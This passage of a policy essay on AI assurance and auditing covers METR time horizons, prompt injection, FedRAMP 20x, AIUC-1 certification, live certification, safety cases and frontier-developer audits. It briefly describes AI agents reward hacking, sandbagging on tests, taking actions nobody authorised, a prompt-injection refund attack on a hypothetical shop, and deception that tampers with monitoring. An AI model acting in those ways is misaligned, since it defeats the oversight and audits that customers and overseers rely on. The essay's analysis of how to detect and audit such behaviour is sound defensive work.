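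The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Most are software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, which would put real work about a year and a half behind the chart if both grew at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening because AI is improving more slowly on real work. The comparison has weaknesses, because Naam derives the extrapolations from another index of AI capability and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But it is a good reason to treat ten doublings as an upper estimate for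 most companies.

Even a correct count of doublings wouldn't show how fast a requirement goes out of date. A rule that limits an agent to the access it needs applies equally to a ten-minute task and a week-long one, while a rule that a person must check the result goes out of date sooner. Someone can read every step of a ten-minute task, but a week-long task may contain thousands of steps, and a reviewer who sees only the final result could miss that the agent copied a customer file.

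The calculation shows that a committee can no longer assume the agents it describes in its first draft will resemble the ones in use when it publishes. It can't show that AI guidance lags further behind its technology than container guidance did, because containers have no comparable measure of progress.

### Risks without an agreed safeguard

When the PCI Council wrote its container guidance, engineers already knew most of what it recommended, so the Council mainly had to collect this knowledge and get people to agree on it.

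There is less evidence to collect for prompt injection. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the problem might never be fully mitigated, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the data they read. A requirement to "prevent prompt injection" would be easy to write, but no company could honestly show that it complied.

Agents that go beyond their instructions are an even newer problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's security measures or limits. Prompt injection doesn't count, because somebody did instruct the agent. The document's ten practices include checking that the monitoring works and verifying containment before restarting an agent. The agencies reasonably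 expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, but this leaves an auditor with little to test against.

A catalogue can still require partial safeguards, as the PCI Council's standards for taking payments on ordinary phones do. For prompt injection, it could require a cap on what a deceived agent can spend or delete. Prompt injection resembles phone payments more than containers, which is discouraging because the Council took more than seven years to produce the first of its phone standards.

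### Testing something that keeps changing

AI agents are less consistent than containers made from the same image. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An audit can miss questions that an AI agent answers correctly only some of the time. Suppose Fennel puts each of its 500 sample questions to its customer-service agent once. A question that the agent answers correctly half the time has a 50% chance of passing. If Fennel asked it six times, the chance of six correct answers would be under 2%. But repetition only helps with questions Fennel has thought of, and a customer who words a question differently may get a different answer.

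The supplier can also change the model between audits. CIS says that behaviour shifts with every model update. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra reports that METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. At that pace, a supplier could replace its model four times between yearly surveillance audits.

Cloud providers change their services constantly too, so this difference is one of degree. But a provider that patches a database normally tries to keep query results the same, while a new model is supposed to give different answers. Even METR struggles to keep up with new models, because an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a measured horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

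Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a product will behave well in use when the product is an AI system than when it is a firewall. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR also has to check for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. A company that relied only on automatic scores could record such a run as a success.

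The newer tests include work that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged the results. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close. An auditor who saw only the models' coding scores would have expected better evaluations.

### How ordinary are AI incidents?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it matters little to most companies, because their AI systems usually fail for the same reasons as everything else: someone left an account open, nobody read the logs, or a supplier was careless. The older catalogues already cover all of these. NIST, NSA and CISA partly agree. They write that incidents with agents highlight the importance of traditional security, but they also see new problems.

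Some incident data supports the sceptic. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces between programs) and misconfigured cloud services that ran AI. Capital One's misconfigured firewall was a similar kind of failure.

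(The "one in four" in IBM's title refers to something else, namely attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware. Those attacks say nothing about whether a company's own AI is secure.)

The two causes add up to at most 54%, and less if organisations could name more than one. That is weak support for "most", and IBM's announcement doesn't give the other causes. The sample is also small. If just over 120 organisations had such a breach, each cause accounts for about 33 of them. IBM also sells access-management products, so it benefits when a survey finds that access is the problem.

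The categories don't separate ordinary failures from AI-specific ones very well either. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and an agent then misuses a plug-in, a company might reasonably report the incident as a compromised plug-in. Attacks with no ordinary equivalent also occur. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach by model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour) at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

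Ordinary controls can limit the damage even when the cause is new, which is a better argument for the sceptic than the survey figures. The prompt injection against Fennel was an AI-specific attack, but an ordinary check on each refund would have stopped much of it. If a company's agents share an administrator's password, fixing that is almost certainly more urgent than adding a new AI control.

But a survey of breaches counts only cases in which someone broke into a system. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, slides from its May 2026 workshop, separates planned work on attacks against AI from planned work on misuse and malfunction, where the concern is harm to people. When Fennel's new model promised refunds that the shop didn't offer, nobody had broken in and every account had the correct access rights, so neither IBM's survey nor a review of those rights would have recorded the error.

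## Ways to keep AI assurance current

If the only outside check on Fennel's agent is a yearly audit, an auditor might not learn for months that a new model is promising refunds the shop doesn't offer. Several proposals would shorten that gap, and companies and governments are already trying some of them.

### Lasting objectives with a faster annex

A standards body could split a standard into a main text and a technical annex. The main text would set objectives meant to last for years, such as "the agent takes only authorised actions", and the annex would list current attacks, tests and pass marks. The full committee would vote on the objectives, while a small group of specialists would revise the annex every few months.

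AIUC-1, a certification framework for AI agents, is an example of a fast update cycle. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up working with the AICPA on AI certification, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering subjects such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, reports that AIUC reviews the text every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. By comparison, national bodies at ISO get 8 to 16 weeks just to comment on one committee draft.

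The drawback of frequent updates is that companies have to keep up with changing requirements. A company that sells only a text chatbot can ignore new voice controls, but it has more work to do if AIUC changes a test it has already passed. A large supplier can assign someone to follow the revisions, while a ten-person firm may have to pay a consultant every quarter. A standards body could limit the burden by making annex changes compulsory only once a year and issuing urgent additions as guidance in between. Certificates would then have to show which version of the annex the auditor used.

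AIUC can also move quickly because it doesn't need the agreement of national standards bodies. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits the framework's auditors itself, so calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on the company's own authority.

### Continuous evidence and FedRAMP 20x

Samples can mislead even an honest auditor. A former SOC 2 auditor, writing for the training organisation SANS, recalls companies that installed no patches until two weeks before the audit. A few servers sampled during the audit would have looked fine. In a SANS exercise, a script reads a year of patch records for 100 servers. On average, the servers had gone about nine days without a patch, which is reasonable, but one had gone 106 days. The former auditor taught this kind of automation and ran a SOC 2 company, so may have had an interest in promoting it, but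 anyone with the same records can repeat the calculation.

The American government is trying this on a larger scale. FedRAMP, its programme for assessing cloud providers, has built a faster process called 20x around "Key Security Indicators", which measure security outcomes. Providers mostly described their security in prose under the old process. With 20x, a provider might run a script every hour that lists administrators who can log in with only a password, producing machine-readable output that an agency's software can check.

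| Stage | Period | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 |
| Phase 2 pilot | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions; first authorisations on 6 March, six more by 27 April |
| Full programme | To 3 November 2026 | Seven entry-level certifications and one at Class C, close to the old "moderate" level |

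The first two rows come from FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* and its Phase 2 recap (FedRAMP, 2026). The last comes from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026), which adds that nearly 100 more products are in the process. Perplexity, an AI search company, earned that first full Class C certification. About 26 other products, including ChatGPT, had pilot certifications at Class B or C.

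These figures measure demand and speed but don't show whether security improved. FedRAMP said it lacked data on how widely agencies used the pilot products, and nobody has yet compared breaches under the old and new processes. The Phase 1 backlog suggests that an automated process still needs reviewers.

A script can also repeat the same error every hour. If a provider's script leaves out one group of administrators, the dashboard will show no problem while those accounts remain exposed. The assessor therefore has to read the code as well as its output. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors had done this, but that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test. Yearly independent assessments will continue, and from 1 January 2027 providers must include every indicator in them, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

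The indicators cover the security of cloud services, so Perplexity's certification is not evidence that its answers are accurate. But the method would help with part of Fennel's problem, since an hourly count of refunds would have exposed the weekend attack long before Monday. Bad advice about bookcases is much harder to count, because someone has to recognise it as bad first.

### Certificates that reopen after a change

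Most certificates expire on a set date, regardless of how the product changes before then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "live certification" instead. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate pending review.

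Fennel's certificate could include triggers like these. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Change | Trigger | What Fennel must do | Certificate in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces or updates the model | Repeat the 500 questions and a set of attacks, and send the auditor the results within ten days | Marked "under review" |
| New tool | The agent gains a tool that can spend money, delete records or contact outsiders | Reassess the risks and test the tool before launch | Excludes the new tool |
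| Wider permissions | The refund limit rises more than 25% above the certified limit, or the agent can read a new kind of personal data | Repeat the impact assessment and obtain the auditor's review | Excludes the new permission |
| Unexplained behaviour | The error rate exceeds 3% for two weeks running | Find the cause and retest | Suspended until the retest |

The fourth trigger is there because a supplier may update its model without telling Fennel. The wording of the third matters because if Fennel compared each new limit only with the previous one, four increases of 20% would take the limit from $200 to about $415 without triggering a review.

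Frequent retesting costs money, and a company may delay switching to a safer model because the change would trigger a new review of its certificate. Letting companies deploy urgent security fixes first and test them afterward would reduce such delays. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require recertification.

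FedRAMP has taken two steps in this direction. Its Phase 1 pilot authorisations lasted only 12 months, and since February 2026 cloud providers have been able to notify the programme of a significant change instead of submitting a change request. Notification is quicker, but it protects customers only if someone reads the notices and can act on them.

### Testing the system as well as the company

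An outsider can test the agent directly, as laboratories already do with apps that take card payments on phones, instead of checking that Fennel's staff test it. The tests produce measurements for one version, such as the share of wrong answers and the number of successful attacks.

A measurement needs a margin of error. Fennel's 15 wrong answers out of 500 come to exactly 3%, its limit. But if the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, the true rate could easily be from about 2% to 5%. To be 95% confident that it was below 3%, Fennel would need eight wrong answers or fewer. The same arithmetic doesn't work for attacks, because attackers look for a method that works and then repeat it, rather than picking methods at random.

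Tests can also be gamed. If Fennel knows the 500 questions in advance, it can tune the agent to answer them and change nothing else. A supplier could submit a more cautious model than the one it sells, and a model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability during a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend private questions, test environments that the company can't observe, and statistical checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

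AIUC-1 combines an annual audit with frequent tests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must have third parties test for harmful and out-of-scope answers at least every three months. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, so buyers should ask which controls were tested.

AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's team also carries out the initial gap assessment with the supplier. The PCI Council, by contrast, doesn't let assessors judge controls they helped design. The supplier chooses its AIUC-1 auditor and decides which of its products count as agents, because the framework doesn't define "agent".

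AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps the company honest because AIUC would lose money if agents it certified caused damage. But according to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission on another insurer's policies and doesn't bear the full risk, which weakens the argument.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To make one, a company has to explain why its safeguards are enough, rather than just confirm on a checklist that it has them. Engineers already write safety cases in safety-critical industries, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced them for its own models.

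Suppose Fennel claims that fraudulent refunds can't cost it more than $2,000 a day, even if every prompt injection succeeds. It could support the claim in four steps:

- Only a separate payment program can move money, and the agent can't change that program.
- The program rejects any refund above $200.
- After ten refunds in a day, it sends the rest to a member of staff.
- Testers took control of the agent and could not get past either limit.

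Ten refunds of $200 come to $2,000, so the conclusion follows if the evidence is sound and staff stop the fraudulent refunds that reach them. During the weekend attack, these limits would have cut the loss from $12,000 to at most $4,000. Anyone reading the case can also see when the argument needs revision. If Fennel raised the limit per refund to $500, ten refunds would come to $5,000 and the claim would no longer hold.

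Companies write their own safety cases and choose what to claim, which is the weakness of this approach. Fennel's argument about refunds could be sound but irrelevant to its advice on bookcases. Reviewers can also miss a false assumption if they all share it, so the reviewer should be someone with a reason to look for one. Small firms can manage a two-page case for a narrow use like this one. It is far harder to make the case that a general-purpose model won't help anyone build a weapon, because that depends on testers having found everything the model can do.

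### Audits of frontier developers

Fennel can test its agent, but it can't inspect its supplier. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most advanced models, and want those audits to cover models used only by a company's own staff. They propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust the result.

| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
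|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mainly sends the system inputs and studies its outputs, for a few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, records and staff, for months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas outside the sample |
| 3, high | Full access and continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
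| 4, very high | Adds unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

They recommend the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. They call the costs very uncertain. A small shop could not afford such an audit, but a leading developer could, and customers like Fennel could all rely on the same report.

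In early December 2026, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

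Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (11 September 2026) reports that California's governor has signed laws under which the state will set standards for auditors and bar unregistered ones. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, would license audit organisations. OpenAI supports requiring independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

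None of these laws can quickly produce more people able to do the work. Many of the experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would let such people take part in an audit if they disclosed their shares, but not lead it. Testing methods are also inadequate, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

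Auditors also depend on their clients for income. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House agreement would get almost 17% of its income from each if they paid equally. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay at the third level and above, and called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and two work for AIUC, so some of their employers would benefit from a larger market for audits. Their proposal to restrict how auditors earn money goes against that interest, which makes it more credible.

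### Eighteen initiatives, some of them new

Companies that want guidance on AI security can now choose from many groups. Zenity (2026), a vendor of security for AI agents, mapped 18 initiatives, including older groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. It says "at least six" launched between April and August 2026.

Seven of the 18 initiatives work on the security of AI agents, mostly without visible coordination. If each group defined an agent's identity differently, a supplier might have to produce several sets of evidence for the same safeguard. CX Today's *AI cybersecurity needs collective defense* raises the related problem of too much choice for buyers. However, only two or three of the initiatives deal with certification and compliance, so most will never issue a document that a supplier could show a customer. Competition also has some value while nobody knows which safeguards work best.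 Zenity suggests a light coordinating body to track who is working on what, which would cost little and leave the groups free to disagree.

### What to ask when shown an AI certificate

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital an appointment-booking agent and presents an AI certificate. The hospital can ask five questions without waiting for a new standard.

| Question | A useful answer | A reason to ask more |
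|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | The booking agent, its tools and the patient data it can read | "Our AI platform" |
| When did the auditor do the work? | The dates of the audit and of the latest retest | Only an expiry date |
| Which model version did the auditor examine? | The exact version, and whether the hospital will get the same one | "The latest model" |
| What did anyone test? | The number and kind of tests, who ran them, and the failures | A list of policies |
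| What has changed since? | A dated list of new models, tools and permissions, with retest results | "Nothing significant", with no definition of significant |

The answers a buyer can expect depend on the type of certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may have no test results for this agent, but a supplier with an AIUC-1 certificate should have some. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

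A supplier may refuse to share the full report but agree to a summary, or to a call with the person who ran the tests. The hospital can also use the contract to require the supplier to announce a new model before switching to it. And it can test the agent with 50 of its own questions, including some from patients who write poor English or want to cancel someone else's appointment. It can keep these questions private and repeat them after every update.
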